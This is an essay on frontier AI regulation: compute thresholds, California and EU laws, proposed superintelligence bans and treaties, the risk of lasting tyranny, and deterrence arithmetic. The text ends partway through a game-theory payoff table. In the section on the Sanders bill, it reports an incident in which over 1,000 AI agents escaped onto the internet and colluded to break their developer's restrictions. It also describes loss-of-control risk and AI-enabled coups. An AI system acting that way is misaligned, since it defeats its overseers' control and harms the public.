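# Reducing AI risk without large-scale state coercion: the options between voluntary pledges and enforced bans

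## What lies between a voluntary pledge and an enforced ban

Frontier AI regulation consists of the promises, laws and official powers that companies and governments use to try to keep the most capable AI models from causing mass harm. Most of it dates from 2023 or later. The mildest measures are pledges, which a company makes and can take back. The most severe are proposed bans on the most powerful models. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe also fear a state that could enforce such a ban. For them, the practical question is how much safety the measures in between can provide and how much power they would give the state.

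### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A general-purpose AI model is software that has learned from very large amounts of data to do many different tasks, from writing text to operating a computer. A frontier model is one of the most capable such models of its time. That definition shifts with the technology, which makes it hard to use in a law, because a company needs to know in advance whether the law applies to it. Most of the laws so far therefore rely on a proxy, the amount of computing power (or "compute") used to train the model. Compute is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step of arithmetic.

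*California SB 53* (2025), a state transparency statute, sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the first. It puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. The Washington think tank CSIS noted in *Toward a Federal Framework* that outside estimates in May 2026 put only three models above California's threshold and around fifteen more between the two, which would put about eighteen above the European one.

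Compute is an attractive yardstick. According to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, it tracks capability closely for a given type of model, is fairly easy to measure and verify, and automatically spares small developers. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) instead defines frontier AI by capability alone, with no fixed threshold. That works for a study, but it would give a company's lawyers little help in deciding whether a rule applies. Governments also use different terms. In *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the Institute for Law & AI lists "dual-use foundation models" from an American executive order and "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" from European law, and cautions that the terms are not synonyms.

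Whatever the definition, few companies meet it. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of such developers in the United States at five to ten. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much hardware the five largest were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip: about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These estimates have wide margins of error. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware. Epoch AI also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned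 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

This concentration makes a middle course possible, because a government can supervise ten companies without inspecting anyone's laptop. But the argument holds only while dangerous capability stays expensive. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Californian bill, in September 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones it covered. If he was right, rules on a few large developers will miss part of the danger, and stopping the rest would require supervising many more people.

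### Catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or comparable damage. One of its two main sources is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to build a weapon or attack a computer system. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

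The other source is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to do so, and people must have deployed it where it has enough access to do harm. The tendency could come from a malicious instruction, but researchers more often worry about misalignment, meaning that training has left a system with goals its developers did not intend. In one harmless laboratory case, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

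Experts disagree sharply about how likely humans are to lose control of AI. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Much of the dispute over regulation stems from this disagreement, because people who take extinction seriously will tolerate far more state power to prevent it.

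Legislators have still had to set numerical thresholds. SB 53 covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. Information that anyone could find elsewhere does not count. European rules also cover violations of fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation. There are decent reasons for the longer list, but it widens what regulators may investigate, and manipulation is much closer to ordinary political speech than chemical weapons are.

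### What counts as large-scale coercion

All laws involve some coercion, including SB 53, which subjects companies to civil penalties. "Large-scale state coercion" here has a narrower meaning: control that either reaches the general population or gives one authority unchecked power over who may develop or use AI. A requirement to register every privately owned powerful graphics card would qualify because it reaches the general population, even if officials applied it fairly. A decree letting one minister choose which companies may train models would also qualify, even if it affected only about ten companies, because no one could hold the minister accountable. Both raise the fear of authoritarian overreach, in which powers granted for AI safety are used to punish opponents, reward allies, control speech or entrench rulers.

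The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) traces the worry about unchecked power through John Locke, who in 1689 contrasted settled, published laws with "extemporary Arbitrary Decrees", and Friedrich Hayek, who held in 1944 that people should be able to foresee how a government will use its coercive powers and plan around them. Hayek's version leaves little room for officials to use their judgement. Later scholars of administrative law thought this absurd, since no modern state could run on fixed rules alone. A more moderate view is concerned with how the law frames and authorises officials' discretion. That view fits AI better, because any list of dangers that a legislature writes down will soon be out of date.

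*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination to AI governance. On this account, domination is an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives. A power can therefore be objectionable before anyone has abused it, and a government's good record is only a partial answer to that objection.

### The range of instruments

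From least to most binding, the main instruments are these:

- A pledge is a public promise that no law obliges a company to make or keep, such as the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 AI companies signed in 2024.
- A disclosure duty obliges a company to publish or report facts about its models and safety practices, including accidents, which SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report in most cases.
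- A mandatory test obliges a company to evaluate a model for dangerous abilities, sometimes through outsiders, as Illinois does in its S.B. 315.
- Liability makes a company pay for harm it has caused, often only where it failed to take reasonable care.
- A licence is official permission that a company must obtain before it trains, releases or uses a model; under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky systems.
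- A cap on compute or speed limits how large a training run may be, or how fast developers may move to more capable models, even if they are careful.
- A ban forbids a whole class of models or research, and the state must enforce it against everyone able to break it.

The order of these options from pledge to ban is rough, and liability is hard to place in it. Under a liability rule, a company may not have to do anything when it releases a model, but losing one lawsuit could cost it more than any fine for failing to file a report.

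### Binding force and discretion

The measures on that list differ in how binding they are and, separately, in how much discretion their enforcers have. Discretion means an official's freedom to decide a case without fixed criteria, stated reasons or review. Because the two vary separately, a step down the list does not necessarily bring the country closer to a police state.

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) draws a similar distinction in international law. It separates obligation (whether a rule legally binds), precision (how clearly it defines the conduct it requires) and delegation (whether third parties have authority to interpret and apply it), and argues that each can vary independently. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is binding and precise but delegates almost no authority. The Sherman Act, the main American competition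 statute, is binding but vague, and leaves others to work out its meaning. Some United Nations agencies exercise delegated authority under rules that are neither binding nor precise. Delegation is not the same as discretion, since an independent court that gives reasons has less discretion than a minister who gives none. But an official who applies vague rules without court review has about as much discretion as a legal system can give.

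Suppose a statute requires any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to send an agency the results of three named tests at least 30 days before release. The agency may check only whether the file is complete. The company owes $1 million for each day the file is late, and it can challenge the fine in court. This rule is fully binding, but it is also narrow and predictable. A competent lawyer could work out its effects in an afternoon, and the official who runs it has very little discretion to favor friends or punish critics.

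Suppose a ministry invites AI companies to show it new models before release. No law requires them to accept, and the ministry has published no criteria or deadline. One company, whose founder has criticised the government, declines. Over the next month, its export permits stall and a public contract lapses, both without explanation. A rival whose owner dines with the minister gets a friendly call within a day. Soon every company takes part, and none can appeal because the ministry has never formally decided anything. This example is also invented, but it is plausible. CSIS describes the US government setting up a voluntary pre-release framework in June 2026 and, in the same month, using export controls to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.

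Narrow rules can't be used everywhere, even though they are much safer, because they go out of date as AI techniques change. SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gained much of its ability from taking more time to "think" about each question, along with a far smaller version, o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. They would rather regulate large companies as a whole, using a trigger such as total yearly spending on AI research, which a change of technique is less likely to make obsolete.

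The European Union lets officials change which models its rules cover. The European AI Office can designate a model that falls below the threshold, and the European Commission can amend the thresholds. SB 53, as the Center for Data Innovation points out, requires only a yearly reassessment. Its drafters considered letting the state's attorney general propose wider coverage, subject to the legislature's consent, but dropped the idea. The European method will keep up with the technology better, but it also lets officials choose whom to burden, which makes safeguards on that choice more important.

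### Four questions for any instrument

A measure's place on the range from pledge to ban is therefore not enough to judge whether to trust it. It is more useful to know whom the measure affects, who decides, what someone must show first, and who can overturn the decision.

The options also differ in which developers they cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats this as the basic problem of design, since regulation is proportionate only if the burden on each company matches the risk it creates. Coverage can also grow without anyone voting to extend it, because a fixed computing threshold takes in more developers every year as computing gets cheaper. The licence-like scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would raise its threshold over time so that it only ever affects a small number of systems.

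The decision-maker may be the company itself, an outside assessor, an agency, a minister, a court, or an industry body with legal powers. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has examined the last option in detail. Critics of such a body expect it either to fall under the industry's influence or to produce stifling rules. Every other candidate has weaknesses too. For example, a company under commercial pressure wants to release its product, and a minister may have friends in the industry.

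A law can require the government to demonstrate danger before it intervenes, or require the developer to demonstrate safety before it proceeds. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. They also find that tests before release do not reliably predict how risky a model will be in the world. A government that must prove danger may therefore never do so in time. Since nobody can yet prove that a model is safe, a developer required to do so depends on an official's willingness to accept less than proof.

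For Rost, the test of non-domination is whether the people affected by a decision can, in practice, challenge, review and override it. In the design that Lawfare describes, a company could appeal an industry body's decision to the body's government supervisor, and then to a federal court. Appeals also need to be quick, because a ruling that takes two years is of little use to a company whose model will be obsolete in one. People who live with the risk may also want to contest a decision that a model is safe. Under a pledge they have no one to appeal to, since the company that made the promise can also withdraw it.

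## Why strict control of AI could itself cause lasting harm

Enforced bans appeal to people who have stopped trusting the industry's promises, largely because a company can withdraw from a pledge but not from a ban. Many of these people expect tests and licences to fail too, because nobody yet knows how to make a system far smarter than humans safe, and a government inspector would know no better than the developer. Some opponents of a ban also take the danger seriously, but fear that the powers needed to enforce it would lead to a tyranny nobody could undo.

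### What supporters of a ban propose

Their main target is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The most developed case against building it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence made with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, is meant as an illustration and acknowledges that it was not written by policymakers or people who know international law well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) develops the idea in more detail, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses its fifty pages for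 a wider audience.

A reader can support such a treaty without sharing the book's near-certainty. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries already demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. A less detailed public statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, drew wider support. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public backing.

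In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has put forward two very different bills. In March 2026 he introduced *S. 4214* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. It would be simple to enforce, because a data centre is a big building with a large power supply, and an official could check compliance without looking at what the computers inside were doing. But it would leave the owners of existing data centres free to train whatever they liked.

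Sanders's second bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed with Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. The announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited an episode in July in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek a ban on superintelligence.

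The bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than MIRI does. Its definition covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, a common term for AI that roughly matches humans across a wide range of tasks. Whether a product already on sale was treated as illegal could therefore depend on whether an official agreed with Brockman. The new agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found, so a judgement that experts dispute could determine whether a model was destroyed.

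California's legislators have proposed something narrower. On 7 December 2026 they introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). In *RTFB*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes one of that day's bills, SB 11, as an outright moratorium. SB 11 appears to be State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, which would pause work on recursive self-improvement, or AI that can improve itself without human intervention, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills*. It would be difficult to decide what such a pause covers, because engineers at AI companies already use AI to write code. An inspector would have to look inside the company to judge when a helpful tool had become a self-improving system.

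A state moratorium, however strict, poses little risk of permanent tyranny because companies could move some of their work elsewhere, courts could strike it down, and Congress could override it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) mentions a bipartisan federal draft that would block state laws on AI model development for three years. A Californian pause would be easy to escape, which is also why MIRI wants a treaty.

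### How a worldwide ban would work

Scher and colleagues base their proposed agreement on the observation that training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing Executive Council. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Companies have already released models trained with more operations than that, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models.

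Governments would first have to find the chips. Intelligence services and police would combine supply-chain records, compulsory reports, electricity data, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025), or their equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the machines.

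The agreement would also forbid some research. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but they think a limit on chips would not last without them. Better algorithms have been cutting the operations needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year, which would quickly erode the limit. As a rough illustration, if an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them need about two years to perform 10^24. After three more years of progress at the same rate, a developer could get the same capability from one twenty-seventh of the operations, which the 16 chips could perform in less than four weeks.

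The same paper estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. The coalition would use export controls and sanctions against countries outside the agreement, and could then escalate to other ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" their work. The restrictions might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agree on which methods work.

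### How control could lead to lasting tyranny

The first objection to a ban of this kind is the amount of enforcement it requires. A country that stops alone gains little, because others continue. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would buy about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the two countries without worldwide enforcement would fail within a couple of years. An effective ban therefore needs an authority that can find chips anywhere and decide what their owners may do with them.

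Controlling AI chips would give an authority a great deal of power, because the chips have so many uses. That power would reach further than control of uranium, which governments have had for decades and which supporters of a ban often use as a comparison. Uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, and a state can supervise power stations without supervising the people who use the electricity. Scientists, hospitals, film studios and political campaigns use AI chips directly, so an authority that decides which computations are allowed has some power over all of them, unless engineers find a way to detect dangerous uses without exposing the rest.

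The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described when a society might want such an authority anyway. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless the world greatly strengthens its policing and global governance. Robin Hanson's post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes Bostrom's best-known example, an imagined history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments in that world might have to confiscate all the glass. The Next Web (2019) lists his four possible ways to prevent such devastation: restricting technological development, ensuring that there is no large population of people with the ordinary range of human motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks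 it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Frontier AI still requires a warehouse of equipment, so it is not yet like the bomb made from glass. If algorithms kept improving, it would require less, and a government that had promised to prevent catastrophe by controlling chips would have to control smaller and smaller collections of them. Scher and colleagues say that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it worked. Their research ban is meant to prevent this. If research continues despite the ban, officials will have to choose between giving up and monitoring computers in people's homes, and they will already have an agency with the staff to do the monitoring.

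On this argument, such power also attracts abuse. The people who write the treaty may have good motives, but others will be running it within thirty years. Ambitious people will seek the posts for what they control, and much of the evidence about violations will be secret, so the public will have trouble telling a justified raid from a political one. A president could hurt an opponent's business by ordering needless inspections of its chips. The danger is greater when a ban begins while democratic institutions are already weakening, since the first people to hold the new powers may be the least willing to give them up.

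Past abuses of power have at least come to an end. In a 2005 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that the best thing one can say about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume more or less normal lives. These regimes depended on particular rulers, who aged, and on large numbers of soldiers, police and informers, any of whom might refuse an order.

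AI could remove both limits. Software can read every message in a country without getting tired or sympathising with the writer, and robots or automated weapons could replace soldiers who might otherwise change sides. A dictator could also set up systems that keep enforcing the regime's rules after the dictator dies. If the regime covered the whole world, people would have no free country to flee to or compare it with. Critics of a ban call this "lock-in", and these dangers are why they class it with extinction rather than with the ordinary drawbacks of regulation.

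*The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) examines whether a stable totalitarian order could arise across the world. Caplan put the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more at 5% (Econlib, 2008). He called this figure a guess, and it is not a direct estimate of what a ban on AI would do. But he also warned that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes might be creating a greater threat, and he concluded that the history of totalitarianism favours moderation and inaction.

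That warning has a precedent. In 1951, Bertrand Russell wrote that by the end of the century humanity would have destroyed itself, fallen back into barbarism, or come under a single government with a monopoly of the major weapons. None of these happened. The example deserves limited weight, because nobody would be around to cite it if humanity had destroyed itself, and because the world came close to nuclear war more than once. But it does show that an intelligent person can be mistakenly certain that only world government can prevent catastrophe.

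### What supporters of a ban reply

A ban on AI development that held for decades would probably have to reach well beyond a few large data centres. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and a law aimed only at the largest training runs would not touch ordinary people. But algorithmic progress would probably make such a law useless in a few years. The MIRI proposal is meant to last for decades, so its limits are much stricter. Its threshold is 16 H100s, which a university department or a start-up can exceed, and its rules on research apply to individuals.

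Scher and colleagues also point out that states already control dangerous materials and knowledge. The American government inspects nuclear facilities, restricts the publication of nuclear research and limits exports of sensitive technology, all without becoming a dictatorship. They add that it already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans. This suggests that monitoring chips would add only a little to what the state can already do, but it also means that anyone who seized control of the new system could use the existing surveillance as well.

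The reply I find hardest for opponents to dismiss would be the one about the alternative, and it deserves to be put in full.

Without controls, Scher and colleagues expect a private company to build superintelligence, perhaps with government help and little public oversight. That would leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in existence. They cite 2025 work by Tom Davidson and co-authors on AI-enabled coups, which describes how a leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to that leader. A coup normally fails if enough people refuse to take part, but this kind would need hardly anyone. On this view, the tyranny that critics fear from a ban is at least as likely to come from a company boss or a president whom nobody stopped from building superintelligence.

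If governments obeyed a ban themselves, it would also deny would-be tyrants their best tool. The lock-in argument depends on someone controlling AI good enough to replace soldiers and watch everyone, and the treaty would stop AI from getting much better. But it would be hard to make governments obey. The treaty would gather large numbers of chips into facilities that states monitor, and Scher and colleagues concede that a country which decided to break the agreement might build superintelligence quickly. Washington and Beijing would watch each other for cheating, which offers some protection, but less for a researcher in a small country with no seat on the council. According to its sponsors' summary, the Sanders bill bans development by any "person or entity", but the summary does not mention the armed forces or intelligence agencies. A ban that exempted them would come close to creating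 the monopoly that critics fear.

Supporters of strict control also argue that waiting makes control more intrusive, which ought to trouble anyone who cares about liberty. Until a dangerous model exists, a government needs to monitor only training. Once someone has trained one, the government must also monitor who runs it, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. If Brockman's description of Astra is right, the chance to monitor only training may already be partly gone.

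Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some openings for authoritarian abuse. They propose to reduce these through shared control among several countries, narrowly defined powers and transparency. These safeguards are sensible, but Scher and colleagues do not show how a court or voters could overrule the council. Their comparison with unregulated AI also leaves out intermediate measures, so it is a good argument against doing nothing but a much weaker one against supervising a handful of large developers under laws they can challenge in court.

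### Comparing the two risks

Simple arithmetic helps show what the two sides disagree about. Let *a* be the probability of an AI catastrophe under a given policy, and *c* the probability of permanent tyranny under it, whether from the controls or from someone who uses uncontrolled AI to seize power. If the two are independent, the chance of avoiding both is (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*), so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*). The numbers below are invented.

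| Policy | *a* | *c* | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 10% | 1% | 10.9% |
| Supervision of a few large developers | 6% | 1.5% | 7.4% |
| Worldwide ban | 4% | 3% | 6.9% |

With these figures, the ban is narrowly the best option. If its risk of tyranny were 5% instead of 3%, its total would rise to 8.8%, still better than light rules but worse than supervision. The ban beats light rules if its *c* is below about 7.2%, but beats supervision only if *c* is below about 3.6%. Having a decent intermediate policy available therefore halves the maximum risk of tyranny at which a ban is still the best option. Debates that consider only a ban or no restrictions make the ban look better than it should.

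The result depends even more on how dangerous one thinks AI is. If light rules again carry a 1% chance of tyranny, someone who believes that a ban would cut the chance of catastrophe from 90% to 20% should prefer the ban until its risk of tyranny reaches about 88%. On the same assumption, someone who believes that a ban would cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.4% should reject the ban once its risk of tyranny passes 1.6%. These two people could disagree about a ban even if they agreed completely about how governments abuse power.

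Mowshowitz's change of mind follows this pattern. He endorsed SB 27, another of California's December 2026 bills, which would let the state slow AI development without banning it. He writes that a year earlier he would not have endorsed such a bill, because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks self-improving AI could be less than a year away, so he accepts a risk from government that he used to think was too high.

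The risk also grows the longer a ban lasts. If each year of a ban carried a 0.2% chance that someone would permanently capture the system of control, the risk would be about 1% over five years and 5.8% over thirty. A short pause could therefore be worthwhile even if a long one was not, provided researchers used the time well enough to keep the danger from AI from returning when the pause ended.

The two disasters are probably not independent, which makes the formula misleading. A reckless race between governments could cause a catastrophe and also bring a dictator to power. A catastrophe that killed millions could lead frightened survivors to accept emergency rule that never ended. But human extinction would rule out any later tyranny.

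These connections can reverse a ranking even if the numbers in the table stay the same. Suppose that under supervision, tyranny would arise only after an AI catastrophe. The 1.5% chance of tyranny then falls entirely within the 6% chance of catastrophe, and the chance of at least one disaster is 6%. Suppose also that under the ban, tyranny would arise only where the ban had prevented a catastrophe and the controllers had stayed in power. The two risks then add up to 7%, so supervision has the lower total risk. The formula becomes exact if *c* means the probability of tyranny given that no AI catastrophe happens, but that is harder to guess, and few people who argue about these risks say which probability they mean.

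The formula also weights the two disasters equally. Some people think a permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction because it might contain vast suffering, while others would accept almost any regime that left people alive with some hope that it would fall. With the table's figures, supervision comes out ahead of the ban if permanent tyranny is judged more than about a third worse than an AI catastrophe, even if the two disasters never overlap.

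## How rules on a few companies are enforced

Supervising a few large developers reduces the danger only if they obey the rules. They are rich and racing one another, so one may decide that breaking a rule and paying the fine is cheaper than following it. A law's effect on safety therefore depends on what happens to companies that break it.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

In the usual economic account of deterrence, a company compares the gain from breaking a rule with the expected penalty. Let *G* be the gain, *p* the chance that the authorities catch and punish the company, and *F* the penalty. The company does better by complying if *pF* is larger than *G*, so the penalty must be larger than *G*/*p* to deter violations. If regulators catch and punish half of all violations, the penalty must be more than twice the gain.

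*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to Indian data-protection law. In its illustrative example, complying costs a company 100 million rupees a year, while a violation risks a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and reputational damage of 1 billion. Complying is therefore cheaper if the chance of punishment is above about 3%. With fines that large, compliance depends mostly on whether the regulator has enough staff to find violations.

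A frontier developer has far more to gain. Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), and about $81 billion three months later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), so it grew by roughly $5.3 billion a month. As a rough estimate, if a new model adds one month's growth, or $5.3 billion, to annualised revenue, releasing it a month early would bring in a twelfth of that, or about $440 million.

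The largest fine that SB 53 allows for one violation is $1 million, which is about 0.2% of that gain and would be trivial even if detection were certain. Anthropic takes in that much revenue roughly every six and a half minutes. The estimate of the gain could easily be too high, since revenue is not profit and companies grow for reasons other than new models, so the table also shows a gain one-tenth as large.

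| Chance of punishment | Penalty needed for a gain of $440 million | Penalty needed for a gain of $44 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $440 million | $44 million |
| 50% | $880 million | $88 million |
| 10% | $4.4 billion | $440 million |
| 1% | $44 billion | $4.4 billion |

The largest of these penalties exceeds the $33.2 billion that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026, and a court is very unlikely to impose it for a skipped test. The smaller ones are feasible. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major AI developers are too poor to pay for the harm they cause. But raising the chance of punishment from 1% to 50% deters as much as multiplying the fine by fifty, without requiring the state to ruin companies.

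Anyone can notice that a company has failed to publish a document, but outsiders would find it far harder to tell whether it had run its tests honestly. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a case of the first kind. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing. A fine of about $15 million a day for a missing document would cancel the estimated gain from a month's head start, but for a dishonest test, the fine would matter less than having someone inside the company who could see the test.

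The formula has limits. A huge penalty gives a company more reason to hide its mistakes, which lowers *p*. A developer that expects to win a market worth trillions may accept almost any fine, and a fine imposed after a catastrophe can't undo the harm.

### What else a company can lose

Damage to a company's reputation can matter more than a fine. Customers may leave after a scandal, and so may engineers, whom rivals are eager to hire. A government can add to this pressure by writing safety conditions into its contracts and refusing to buy from companies that break them. It may not need a new law for this, which makes the method quick but also easy to abuse.

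Court orders are more formal and harder to ignore. A company can budget for a fine, but if it refuses a judge's order to withdraw a model, the judge can keep increasing the penalties and may eventually jail the people responsible. Personal liability puts similar pressure on executives from the start. An executive may receive only a small share of the $440 million from an early release, and few would risk prison for it. A vindictive government could abuse this power, so the offence needs a narrow definition, such as knowingly signing a false safety report.

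Companies that break the rules can also lose a legal protection. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reported in 2011 that American law capped the damages an offshore oil operator owed after a spill at $75 million, unless the operator was grossly negligent or had violated an applicable regulation. An AI law could likewise limit damages only for developers that follow the safety rules.

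The most severe measure is to withdraw permission to operate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests making access to the newest AI chips conditional on joining an oversight scheme, since the chips are scarce. Losing that access could hurt a developer more than any fine in the table.

### The enforcement pyramid

Regulators rarely begin with their harshest measure. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) makes the best-known argument for starting gently and proposes an "enforcement pyramid". The wide base contains the measures officials use most often, such as advice and persuasion. Warnings and fines are higher up, and the narrow top contains drastic measures such as closing the business. Officials start at the base, move up if the company does not respond, and come back down once it cooperates.

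Mild measures work because the company knows that stronger ones can follow. Braithwaite explains in *Responsive regulation* that when regulators signal that they can escalate, companies are motivated to cooperate in solving problems while measures are still mild. The regulator also needs intermediate measures. If its only power is to shut down a product used by a billion people, it will hardly ever use that power, and the company knows this. Its threats are believable at each stage if it can first publish a warning, then impose a daily fine, then go to court.

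California's case against OpenAI has followed a similar path. In August 2026 the state announced a formal investigation into an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November it sued, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Going from investigation to lawsuit in three months is fast for a government, but a frontier developer can release a new model in that time.

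Starting at the base of the pyramid is also a poor plan when the first violation could be a catastrophe. Braithwaite describes starting there as only a presumption, so a legislature could require officials to go straight to court if, for example, a model escaped its developer's control. Another problem is that someone has to decide when a company has stopped cooperating. Regulators like the pyramid partly because it leaves so much to their professional judgement, but an official could use that discretion to move a critic up the pyramid quickly and leave a friend at the base for years. Publishing criteria for each step and letting outsiders challenge the official's choice would help. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public interest groups to have a role in regulation.

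### Punishing broken pledges instead of all risk-taking

A regulator also has to decide which conduct to punish. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical game to compare punishing every company that takes risks with punishing only those that voluntarily pledge to be safe and then break the pledge.

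In the game, two companies race to build a powerful AI product. In each round a company is either safe, which costs money, or unsafe, which is free and faster. Both earn some income along the way, in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize, which they split if they tie. If the winner has been unsafe, there is a chance of a disaster that wipes out its gains. With the values that Han and colleagues use in their main runs, where unsafe companies move 1.5 times as fast, and a 50% chance of disaster, their formulas give a company these average payoffs per round:

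| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Company is unsafe** | 76.2 | 38.5 |

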